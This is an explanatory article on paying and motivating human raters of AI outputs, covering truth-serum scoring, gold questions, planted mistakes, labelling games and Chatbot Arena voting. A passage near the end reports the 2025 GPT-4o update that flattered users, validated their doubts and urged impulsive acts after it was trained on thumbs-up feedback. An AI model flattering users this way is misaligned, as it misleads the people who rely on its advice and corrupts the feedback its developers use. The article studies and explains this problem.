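Two experiments tried to separate the effect of the scoring formula from the effect of telling people that honesty pays, and their results differed. Weaver and Prelec gave one group running scores without telling them that honesty would pay, and that group claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. Morgan Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for certain results. Telling people that an MIT algorithm could detect truth-telling reduced cheating, but adding running scores had little further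 effect.

The promise that honesty earns the most may also be false. It holds only if the other raters are honest and the theory's assumptions are met, and in at least one study honest people did not earn the most. A company that makes this promise to long-term raters risks losing their trust when they compare earnings. Lehmann concludes that researchers and businesses shouldn't rely on these payment rules yet, because the evidence is sparse and most of the rules are too complicated for people to understand.

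Developers can also apply the rules to language models, which don't need to understand a formula because training adjusts them directly towards a higher score. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model scores well if its answer helps a judge predict other models' answers. For instance, an answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if it raises the probability that the judge gives to another model's answer from 20% to 40%. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum to train models not to flatter users. But models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement could mislead a developer just as agreement between skimming raters can.

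### Paying on a few known answers

If a company knows the answers to even a few items, it can mix those items in with the rest as gold questions and base the whole bonus on them. Raters don't know which items count, so they have a reason to take care with all of them.

Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou designed a rule of this kind for tasks in which people may skip a question. The company first decides how confident a rater should be before answering, say 75%. Each correct gold answer multiplies the bonus by 1/0.75, or about 1.33, while a skipped question leaves it unchanged and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With three gold questions and a maximum bonus of $1, a rater would earn:

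| Gold questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three correct | $1.00 |
| Two correct, one skipped | $0.75 |
| One correct, two skipped | $0.56 |
| All skipped | $0.42 |
| Any wrong | $0 |

A rater who is 90% sure of an answer should give it, because answering will multiply the bonus by 0.9 × 1.33 = 1.2 on average. A rater who is only 60% sure should skip the question, because answering would multiply the bonus by 0.8 on average. This scheme therefore rewards raters for admitting that they don't know, whereas most bonuses encourage them to guess.

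Someone who skips everything gets 42 cents with three gold questions, but only about 6 cents with ten. Adding questions also makes careful raters more likely to lose the whole bonus, because one mistake is enough to forfeit it. A rater with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten. The calculation also assumes that people care only about their average earnings, but many would rather skip than risk losing the whole bonus.

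Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a simpler contract. The company pays a base fee, uses the gold answers to estimate how careful the rater was, and adds a fixed bonus if the estimate passes a threshold.

More gold questions should make the bonus fairer, because luck matters less in a longer test, but raters can limit this gain by adjusting their effort. If they always worked equally hard, the chance of a wrong decision would fall exponentially with the number of questions. But once a careful rater will almost certainly pass, that rater can take a little less care and still expect to pass. To prevent this, the company has to set the threshold close to the level of care it wants, where luck can still determine whether a rater passes.

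Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where *n* is the number of gold questions, and that no such contract can guarantee a faster rate. By this formula, going from 25 to 100 gold questions divides the variance by only about 2.4. The remaining variance costs the company money, because people who dislike risk want higher pay if luck affects their bonus.

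A bonus that rises steadily with measured quality should do better. Raters have no threshold to aim for, and a little extra care always earns a little more. In their companion paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal one in which the company can see how careful the rater is. With the steadily rising bonus, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so four times as many checks cut it to about a quarter. Both results are mathematical and assume that raters work out how much effort will pay.

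### What the experiment with 90 raters shows

The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues compared ordinary-looking gold questions with ones that gave the answer away. Each rater judged which response was safer in nine pairs and earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both gold questions right.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items: passed both | Accuracy on other items: missed at least one |
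|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The experiment offered every rater the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It shows only that people who pass gold questions also tend to do better on other items, and they might have been just as accurate for a flat £1.

The advantage of ordinary-looking gold questions is also uncertain. The gap between people who passed and people who failed was 11.1 points with ordinary-looking questions and 7.0 with instructed ones. With 45 people in each version and seven other items per person, chance would typically move the difference between those gaps by about five points. The researchers used two gold questions in their experiment but recommend a few dozen to a hundred in practice. They chose the other seven comparisons because the answers were fairly clear, so the results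 provide little evidence about close calls.

### A bonus for checking AI-written sentences

A test at Google DeepMind offered a bonus to some raters but not others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people on Prolific by the hour to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Raters could search the web, and the researchers already had reliable answers to score them against. The bonus test used the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. Raters offered the bonus could double their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right.

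Raters who worked without AI help were 67.3% accurate with no bonus and 68.9% accurate with one. Raters who saw the AI fact-checker's search results and selected evidence were 73.3% accurate without a bonus and 72.4% accurate with one. Neither difference was statistically significant. The bonus made people work more slowly, but they gained little accuracy, as in Enke and colleagues' experiment with a month's income at stake.

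The bonus may have helped with sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged wrongly. Accuracy on those sentences rose from 61.4% to 67.1% among raters who worked without the AI's help. The difference was barely significant and was one of several comparisons, so it could be chance. Since overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, raters with the bonus must have done slightly worse on the remaining sentences.

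A bonus might do more in an ordinary rating job. Jain and colleagues had already told all their raters why fact-checking AI matters, asked them to put quality before quantity and made them pass a quiz. Hourly pay also gave the raters no reason to rush. With these measures in place, there may have been few careless raters left for the bonus to influence. The 80% target was also well above average accuracy, so some raters may have decided they couldn't reach it. Proofreaders may have done the same when Ho and colleagues asked them to find every typo.

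Practice may have mattered more than money. In a later round that included people who had done this kind of work before, raters reached 74.1% on the same sentences with no bonus or AI help.

### When the AI is almost always right

Raters increasingly check labels that an AI has already filled in. If the AI is usually right, they can accept every label and still look accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying for accuracy becomes very expensive in this situation.

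Suppose a check takes 20 cents' worth of effort and always catches a mistake. If the AI is wrong on one item in ten, checking raises the rater's accuracy from 90% to 100%, so the company must pay at least $2 for each correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on one item in a hundred, the company must pay at least $20. The rater is paid that $20 on nearly every item, mostly for agreeing with an AI that was already right.

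Yin, Su and Li prove that when raters are risk-neutral and their pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost must grow at least in proportion to one divided by the AI's error rate. More complicated payment rules can slow this growth, but no rule based only on accuracy can stop it. The proof covers payment for agreement with other raters, as well as gold questions drawn from ordinary items, since the AI is right on almost all of those too.

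Their solution is to plant mistakes. The company replaces the AI's label with a wrong one on a small share of items and pays a bonus only when the rater corrects it. If it plants mistakes on 5% of items and pays $4 for each correction, checking earns the rater 5% × $4 = 20 cents an item on average, however accurate the AI is. The company expects to pay at most 20 cents an item in bonuses, compared with almost $20 under the accuracy rule.

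Raters must not be able to recognise a planted mistake without doing the check, so a company could reuse real mistakes that the AI made and people corrected. In simulations with survey and protein data, Yin, Su and Li reached the same statistical precision for about 70% to 80% less money than with the other methods they tried. Those savings depend on simulated raters who know how often the company plants mistakes and choose their effort accordingly. Real raters may learn to spot the planted mistakes, or stop looking once they think they have found one.

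## What do points, games and leaderboards do to the answers?

Points cost nothing to hand out, so a developer that can't afford a bonus for every careful judgment might try to make the work fun instead. *Gamification* means adding points, badges, ranks or contests to a task that isn't a game. In a *game with a purpose*, people play for entertainment and produce useful labels as a by-product. In both cases the designer decides what earns points, and players soon learn to do whatever earns them.

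### Two strangers and a picture

The best-known game with a purpose is the ESP Game, which went online in August 2003 to collect labels for images on the web. Von Ahn and Dabbish (2004), in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, describe how it works:

1. The game pairs two random players, who see the same image and can't communicate.
2. Each player types words, trying to guess what the other is typing.
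3. As soon as both have typed the same word, they score points and move on. The word becomes a label for the image.
4. The next pair to see the image can't use that word, which is now a *taboo word*. An image can have up to six.
5. When pair after pair gives up on an image, the game retires it.

A session lasts two and a half minutes and has 15 images, with a large bonus for matching on all of them. Players are never asked to describe the picture, only to "think like each other". But the picture is all that the two strangers have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match.

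In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP Game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, and 33 of them played for more than 50 hours each. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that at least 200,000 people had produced over 50 million labels by July 2008.

Most of the labels made sense. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 images, each with six labels, to 15 people who had never played. These people said they would use 85% of the labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and thought only 1.7% had nothing to do with the image. The test was very small, and the images came from the 1,023 that players had labelled most often.

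Players could have cheated by agreeing to type "a" for every image. The game made this difficult by pairing people at random and never pairing two players with the same internet address. If matches suddenly became much faster, it could also replace human partners with recordings of earlier players. These measures work against players who plan to cheat together, but not against a shortcut that players all find independently.

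### Why players typed "tree"

A player who recognises an oak gains little by typing "oak", because the stranger they have to match is much more likely to type "tree" or "green". *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) found such generic labels throughout the data from Google's version of the game. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man". More than a tenth of all taboo words were colours.

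They then wrote a program that played without using the image. From the taboo words, it guessed the words that usually came next. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", for example, it tried "wheels" and "vehicle", then matched its human partner on "truck". It found a match on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of the 1,105 with at least one taboo word.

These figures imply that it matched on only about one image in ten when there were no taboo words. It therefore depended on words from earlier players, who had seen the image, and on a partner who was looking at it. The experiment shows that one player can score well without looking, but if nobody looked, the labels would soon stop describing the images.

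Taboo words mostly led players to closely related labels, such as "sky" after "clouds", rather than to the more specific ones they were meant to encourage. Robertson and colleagues measured the information in each label in bits. A word to which the program assigns probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits. The first label on an image carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth carried 7.5, so each new label tended to add less than the one before.

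People became more inventive as they kept typing. Their first guess for an image carried 8.7 bits of information, while guesses from the fifth onwards carried 11.7. But people paired with the program had usually typed only two or three words when a match ended the turn.

Jain and Parkes explain the habit with a model in which each player chooses how hard to think and then in what order to type the words. A player who makes little effort thinks of only the most common words that fit the image, while one who makes more effort can think of any word that fits. If both players want to match as early as possible, the model has an equilibrium in which they make little effort and type the most common words first. Even if one player's partner thinks hard, that player still does best by making little effort, as long as the partner also starts with common words.

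The time limit makes this worse. Players had 150 seconds for fifteen images, or ten seconds per image, and took about five seconds to enter a word. A player who wants to finish the set has time for roughly two guesses per image, so trying "oak" first uses half the time for that image.

If players care more about matching on a rare word than about matching quickly, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium in the model, because a player who fails to match on "oak" can still match on "tree" later. Thinking hard also becomes an equilibrium under some further assumptions. Jain and Parkes show that it can be enough to add the same number of points for each step from a common word to a rarer one, provided the words vary in frequency roughly as they do in ordinary English.

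Google had already tried something similar by awarding 50 to 150 points depending on how specific a word was. The difference in points was too small to matter. When Robertson and colleagues had their program play for points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95% of the time.

Paying raters for agreement also tempts them to choose the answer they expect others to choose, and the consequences can be worse. Someone who labels an oak "tree" to match other people is at least correct, but a rater who picks the longer of two chatbot answers for the same reason may make the wrong choice.

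### A slower game with harder questions

In Phrase Detectives, a game the University of Essex released in 2008, players work out what a phrase in a text refers to. For example, they might decide who "she" is in "Anna phoned her sister because she was ill". They play alone and without a time limit. New players practise on texts that an expert has marked, and must get at least half of the answers right before they move on.

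At least eight players judge each phrase. If they disagree, four more vote on each interpretation. Players earn points for every answer and more when others agree with them, according to *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (2022). Like the ESP Game, the game therefore rewards players for matching each other's answers, but it also keeps testing them on phrases with known answers.

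Chamberlain, Fort and colleagues (2013), in *Using Games to Create Language Resources*, compared the players' combined answers with those of two experts:

| Type of phrase | Experts agreed with each other | Players agreed with each expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions something for the first time | 93.9% | 96.0% and 93.1% |
| Refers back to something | 93.3% | 72.7% and 70.0% |
| Refers to nothing, like "it" in "it is raining" | 100% | 100% and 100% |
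| Describes something, like "a nurse" in "Anna is a nurse" | 100% | 0% and 0% |
| All phrases | 94.1% | 84.5% and 83.9% |

The overall figure of about 84% is similar to what trained students achieve, but the players' results varied widely by task. They did as well as the experts at recognising a first mention and much worse at tracing a phrase back to an earlier one, which takes more reading. They never gave the experts' answer for descriptions. Chamberlain and colleagues suspect that descriptions are very hard to identify or that the training failed. More players would not have helped, since the majority was already wrong.

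An early test suggested that even a visible clock could discourage checking. Players could see how long each answer had taken, and they complained that they felt under pressure and didn't have time to check their work, although speed didn't affect their score. The designers then hid the clock. In JeuxDeMots, a French word-association game with a time limit, most players found the limit exciting, but several found it stressful and one gave up because of it. A clock may suit a game in which players give the first word that comes to mind, but not one in which they have to read a page of text.

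In the original version of Phrase Detectives, the ten highest scorers made 73% of the annotations. In a later version on Facebook, ten of 612 players made 89% (*Motivations for Participation in Socially Networked Collective Intelligence Systems*, 2012). This may not matter much for grammar if those ten are good at it. But if ten people supplied 89% of the votes on which chatbot answer is better, the developer would mostly learn what those ten people like.

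Some players also cared more about the points than the game. The designers compared each player's habits with the average and noticed one who answered very fast, called every phrase a first mention and disagreed with every interpretation from other players. The player later admitted to using software to fill in the forms. Points can attract cheats even when, as here, nobody is paid per answer.

The game also offered small prizes, some by lottery and some for high scores. On Facebook, players made considerably more annotations in months with prizes, although the number of active players stayed about the same. Chamberlain and colleagues don't report whether accuracy changed in those months.

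The project spent about $84,000 on development, upkeep, advertising and prizes, and players made 2.5 million judgments, or about 30 per dollar. But each phrase needs many judgments, and players had finished only about 84,000 phrases, at a cost of about $1 each. Chamberlain and colleagues roughly estimate that a complex language task on Mechanical Turk costs about the same, while professional annotators who check every item twice cost about $3 a phrase. A game costs little to run once it is built, so its advantage over paid work grows only if people play it for years.

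### Contests with hidden test questions

Medical images offer a better test of accuracy because researchers can compare players with doctors. Several studies have used DiagnosUs, a phone app from Centaur Labs on which people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images.

In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), 426 people watched short lung ultrasound videos and said whether each showed B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs, and whether the streaks were separate or merged. Six experts had already labelled 393 of the videos. The researchers used 195 of these to train and grade the players and kept the other 198 to test the final labels.

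The graded videos were gold questions that decided the prizes, and players saw the correct answer after each one. The app ignored any opinion from a player whose accuracy on their last 50 graded videos was below 80% at the time.

The players submitted 99,238 opinions in about six days, and the app discarded almost two-thirds of them. The majority answer among the remaining opinions matched the experts' majority answer on 87.9% of the test videos. Individual experts matched the experts' majority answer 85.0% of the time on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. That comparison favours the experts, because each expert's own vote helped decide the correct answer. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the other five, the experts averaged 80.8% and the players 87.4%, a significant difference.

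The prizes came to only $1,100 in total, and nobody won more than $25. But the study doesn't show that the contest made people careful, because it had no comparison group who labelled the same videos without points or prizes. It also compared the combined opinion of many players with individual experts, which favours the players because a group's random mistakes partly cancel out. About 70% of the test videos showed no B-lines, so someone who always answered "no B-lines" would have scored about 70%. Several of the researchers also worked for Centaur Labs.

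Much of the contest's accuracy probably came from choosing whose opinions to count. Only 114 of the 426 players contributed to the final labels, and 53% of those had medical experience. Many users of the app also play more to learn than to win prizes. Of the 190 users who gave their main reason for using it in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, 71% wanted to improve their skills, 19% named money and 10% named competition. More than a third were medical students, who learn something useful from the app's corrections.

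Other medical projects report high accuracy. In *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation* (2023), players did the harder job of drawing the streaks. In BioGames, players used a syringe to "kill" malaria-infected blood cells and "collected" the healthy ones. According to *Applications of crowdsourcing in health*, they were 99% accurate overall but missed about one infected cell in 20.

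The choice of test questions can also affect people's answers. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes 24 DiagnosUs contests in which 803 people judged whether skin marks were melanomas. Melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of the images, and players got feedback on whether they were right in only some contests. Both the share of melanomas and the feedback had lasting effects on players' decisions.

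This could be a problem for the ultrasound contest, whose graded videos were split equally among the three diagnoses, although most test videos showed no B-lines. A company that fills its gold questions with dangerous chatbot answers may also teach raters to expect danger and flag too many harmless answers.

### What a leaderboard did to a quiz

*Quizz* tested the parts of a game separately. The system ran advertisements inviting people to test their knowledge of subjects such as disease symptoms or film directors. It mixed gold questions, whose answers were already known, with questions that had no known answer, and worked out the missing answers by combining the responses of players who had done well. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question.

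To reward both knowledge and persistence, the system scored players by how much information they supplied. On a question with two choices, someone who is right half the time supplies no information, because random guessing would do as well. Someone who is right 70% of the time supplies 0.12 bits per answer, and at 90% this rises to 0.53 bits. A player who gives 25 answers at 90% accuracy therefore contributes slightly more than one who gives 100 answers at 70%.

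Different players saw different kinds of feedback. The table shows how each kind changed the average player's contribution, calculated from the coefficients that the study reports:

| What players saw | Answers given | Correct answers | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer after each question | +15% | +15% | +23% |
| Only whether they were right | No clear change | No clear change | +2% |
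| Their number of correct answers | +9% | +9% | −2% |
| A score based on information | +10% | +6% | +4% |
| How many other players got the question right | +3% | +4% | +10% |
| Their rank by percentage correct | −7% | −10% | −5% |
| Their rank by number correct | No clear change | No clear change | −2% |

Most of these changes affected how much people did, not how well they did it. For example, showing the correct answer raised the number of correct answers and the total number of answers by about the same proportion, so the share that were correct hardly changed. Like the medical students on DiagnosUs, players seem to have stayed because they wanted to learn.

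A running count of correct answers led people to give more answers but slightly reduced the total information. The researchers think it encouraged people who knew little to keep playing, since a count can only go up. The information score didn't have this drawback. On a feedback platform, a similar count of finished ratings might encourage the least careful raters to continue.

The smaller differences may be unreliable. The researchers used Poisson regression, a statistical method that assumes people's totals vary only moderately. But many players gave a few answers and left, while others gave a great many, and such wide variation can make chance differences look significant.

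Leaderboards strongly increased how long people kept playing when the quiz was new, but reduced it later. The researchers suspected that newcomers gave up once the top scores were out of reach. In a small follow-up, they ranked players only on the previous week, and participation improved. Because the experiment measured how long people kept playing, it can't show whether a weekly ranking would make them check answers more carefully.

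Badges and levels give people a target they can reach. Chamberlain and colleagues cite research in which players kept going until they reached a new level or a high score and then stopped, but they didn't see this pattern among Phrase Detectives players on Facebook. If raters do work towards a badge, it matters what the badge counts. A badge for 1,000 comparisons gives a rater who has done 980 a reason to hurry through the last 20.

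### Players who knew the answers

Weak players tended to drop out of the quiz, but weak paid workers didn't. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents a question and freelancers $5 to $15 an hour. Both could also earn a bonus based on their score. Even so, most of the paid workers were barely better than chance, and the best was right 68% of the time.

Differences in knowledge seem to explain this gap better than differences in effort. Paid workers spent about a minute on each question, while unpaid players usually answered within ten seconds, apparently because they already knew the answer. The advertising system had learned to find such people. For the medical quizzes, it began placing advertisements on health websites such as Mayo Clinic's, whose readers knew more about diseases than the average online worker.

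In a direct test, the researchers spent the same amount on two campaigns for the same quiz, one aimed at people interested in its subject and one untargeted. The targeted campaign brought in 2,866 answers, compared with 279 from the other, and each of its answers carried about a fifth more information. Most of the benefit came from finding people who wanted to play, and some from finding people who knew more.

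The advertisements were also fairly cheap, costing an average of about 16 cents for each answer that the system could give with 99% confidence. The cost ranged from 2 cents for disease symptoms to 54 cents for matching artists with songs.

A developer could use the same approach to find people who can spot a medical error in a chatbot's answer from memory. It would probably work less well when the rater has to open five sources and compare them with a report. Someone who enjoys a ten-second question may not want to spend 20 minutes on one. Another limitation is that the weak players left partly because they kept seeing that their answers were wrong, and a developer can't give that feedback when there is no known answer.

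### Why so few of these games lasted

Google's version of the ESP Game closed in 2011, after five years. It was good at collecting common labels such as "car", but another picture with such a label was worth very little. Robertson and colleagues had pointed out in 2009 that the web already had millions of searchable images for common words.

Games also have to compete with other entertainment. The ESP Game had constant publicity in the press and on television. Phrase Detectives, which had much less, attracted about 62 new players a month in its first version and 47 a month on Facebook. The average player spent a total of 35 minutes on it. Most people don't enjoy analysing grammar, and a detective theme only partly makes up for that.

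Running a game costs money too. EyeWire, a game in which players trace the paths of brain cells, needs professional engineers to maintain it, according to *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016). Phrase Detectives took six months to build. A game about one chatbot's mistakes could be out of date before it opened, because a newer model would make different mistakes.

DiagnosUs has avoided some of these problems. It offers small cash prizes, it can present new images without changing the game, and many of its users want the practice. A company that wanted volunteers to check AI-written legal advice might do better with law students who need to learn the material than with people looking for a game.

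### Rules that reward a closer look

Robertson and colleagues suggested several ways to get ESP Game players to look more closely at the images, though they hadn't tested them on people. The game could award points in proportion to how much information a word carries, so that "red" would earn little for a sunset and more for a face. It could delay matches on common words, so that "frigate bird" would match immediately but "black" only after ten seconds. Or it could hide the taboo words and give no points for matching on one, which would make obvious guesses risky.

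The information rule reduces the advantage of an obvious word but may not remove it. Suppose a player has time for one guess, and a partner has a 50% chance of typing "tree" and a 10% chance of typing "oak". If every match earns the same points, "tree" earns five times as many as "oak" on average. If the game gives −log₂ *p* points, "tree" earns an average of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points and "oak" earns 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33. A player in a hurry would still type "tree", so the designer would need to offer even more points for rare words or allow more time.

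Another kind of game gives the two players different information. In Peekaboom, one player sees an image and a word, such as "dog", and uncovers small parts of the image until the other can guess the word. The first player has to find the dog, and does best by revealing as little else as possible. In a version for AI-written reports, one player could mark the shortest passage that contains an error, and the other could explain what is wrong with it. A player who had only skimmed the report would have trouble choosing a passage.

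When the answers are known for some items, a game can also reward people for admitting doubt. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, asked 400 Mechanical Turk workers how likely it was that a picture showed a type of blood cell associated with leukaemia. Each worker received $1 and could win another $5, and their chance of winning depended on the squared difference between their stated probability and the truth. The researchers also used images with known answers to adjust each worker's estimates for that person's habits. For example, their formula might turn a usually overconfident worker's 80% into 67%.

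A leaderboard could undo the incentive to report confidence honestly. Suppose two players are both 80% sure that a cell is cancerous, but one says 80% and the other says 100%. The honest player has the smaller squared error on average, as in Hao and Duan's method. But the player who exaggerated scores better whenever the cell is cancerous, which is 80% of the time. In a short contest with hundreds of entrants, some of those who exaggerate will be lucky enough to take the top places. Paying each player according to their own score, as Epping and colleagues did, gives them no reason to exaggerate in the hope of beating the others.

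## What happened when users, volunteers and prize-seekers judged AI?

Most of the experiments so far tested people on tasks other than judging AI, such as finding typos, planets or streaks on a lung scan. But huge numbers of people have also judged AI systems. They include ordinary users, curious visitors to a website, volunteers who wanted to help an open-source project and people who hoped to win money.

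Comparing these cases can show how people behaved under each arrangement and whether anyone's checks caught their mistakes, but not which motive makes people most careful. Nobody assigned the motives at random, and the audience, task and reward all varied between cases. For example, a professor who writes an exam question for a $5,000 prize differs from a ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs-up button in far more than the prize.

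### Users who clicked a thumbs-up

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

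Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a tenth of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up more than a third, the flattering answer scores higher, even though users' ratings haven't changed.

Users weren't paid for their ratings, so they had no financial reason to distort them. Someone who asks whether to quit their job, and enjoys hearing that it's a brilliant idea, reports a real reaction when they click thumbs-up, but they haven't checked whether the advice is good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can click thumbs-up within seconds of reading an answer, long before they find out how the advice worked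 out.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well in automatic tests, although none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery. Some of its expert testers, who know the company's written guidelines and spend a long time with each new model, thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision.

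This case does not establish that payment makes people judge more carefully. The paid experts also had more knowledge, more time and different instructions than the unpaid users, and even they had not explicitly identified flattery as the problem. It is also unclear how much harm the thumbs data did, because the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment.

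OpenAI has since promised that its testers' doubts can block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also plans to run some early trials with users who volunteer to give feedback. Those volunteers may read answers more closely than the average user, but they will probably also be more enthusiastic about AI, so OpenAI could still misjudge what other users want.

### Visitors who voted for free

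University researchers opened Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in spring 2023. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and turns the votes into a public ranking.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena get free use of the models, and many are curious about them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. They expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. Free access gives people a reason to type a question they care about, but it doesn't reward careful voting, because they get the same two answers however they vote.

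To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time, and each of two weaker models. They asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. These experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

| GPT-4 Turbo against | Voters who chose GPT-4 Turbo | Experts who chose it | Voters' agreement with each expert | Experts' agreement with each other |
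|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues call this high agreement. They attribute most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

The agreement looks less impressive after allowing for chance, because voters and experts all usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. If voters and the first expert had chosen independently, at the rates in the first row, they would have agreed on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of the contests, slightly more than the actual 72.8%. For the other three pairings, agreement was between 5 and 12 points above chance. These figures ignore ties, which could change them somewhat. A single vote was therefore little help in predicting which of two particular answers an expert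 would prefer.

Individual votes can be much less reliable when they're used for a ranking, because a ranking depends on the overall shares. Voters picked the same winner as the experts in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin. In the coin-flip model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the voters' shares are what you would expect if 18% to 27% of voters had guessed and the rest had judged as the experts did. Votes of this quality can rank two clearly different models correctly, but they're much less useful for training a model on the individual choices.

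Voters may also have had good reasons to disagree with the experts. They wrote the requests, so they knew better than a graduate student what kind of answer they wanted. Chiang and colleagues note that many requests had no single right answer, which helps explain why the experts disagreed with each other.

The site's early method for spotting bad voters missed many of them. It compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags anyone whose pattern is too unusual. Chiang and colleagues tested it on 25 people whose requests were repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" a hundred times, and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 bad voters and one of the normal ones. Someone who votes carelessly on sensible questions would presumably be even harder to find.

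### Voters who became harder to please

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence that unpaid voters did not lose interest and start clicking at random. The study used 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models whose makers had not changed them. If voters had stopped paying attention, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner in each pair should have fallen towards half. That share held steady in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

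The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same two unchanged models. Among the 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

Chen and colleagues found the same trend when they tracked individual voters by internet address, so a change in who took part can't be the whole explanation. People who first voted in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had started in 2023. The trend held for easy requests and in all seven of the most common languages. Seeing a particularly strong model in one contest did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that their standards rose gradually as AI improved.

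Voters may have expected more, or they may have started reading more carefully and noticing more faults. The votes don't show which explanation is right.

Either way, the result is a reason for caution in interpreting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who give a thumbs-down are comparing an answer with what they have come to expect, much as they do when they vote "both are bad". If a company's thumbs-down rate rose by half, as the "both are bad" share did in those 14 pairs, the company might think it had damaged its model when only the users had changed.

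Chen and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each month's change in harshness from pairs that didn't include a given model, then subtracting it from that model's results. On average, the correction cut the upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do the same by keeping a few old models in its tests as a fixed reference.

### Companies that played for votes

Voters gain nothing from a high place on the leaderboard, but the companies that make the models do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best result, which can raise a company's score even if every vote is honest. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

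Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in how much voters like them, the company gains more by picking the top scorer. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes that pick a winner.

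The site also showed voters the large companies' closed models more often than open ones, and removed fewer of them. Those companies therefore collected more data on what voters like, which they could use in training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that developers end up fitting their models to the site instead of improving them generally.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. That seems too strong, since Arena's voters chose the same winners as experts who had checked the facts. But one model was clearly better in that test. When two models are nearly equal, a more attractive style could easily decide the winner.

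In 2024, Arena's researchers estimated how much an answer's length and formatting affected its chance of winning. They found that length mattered most, and published a second ranking that adjusts for both factors. Some smaller models that tended to write long answers dropped several places. The adjustment can also penalise answers that are long for a good reason.

People can also vote dishonestly. In a 2025 simulation, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues estimated that about a thousand planted votes could change a model's place in the ranking. Chen and colleagues cite more recent research in which removing a handful of votes changed which model came first. Hiding the models' names makes cheating harder, but a determined voter may recognise a model by its writing style.

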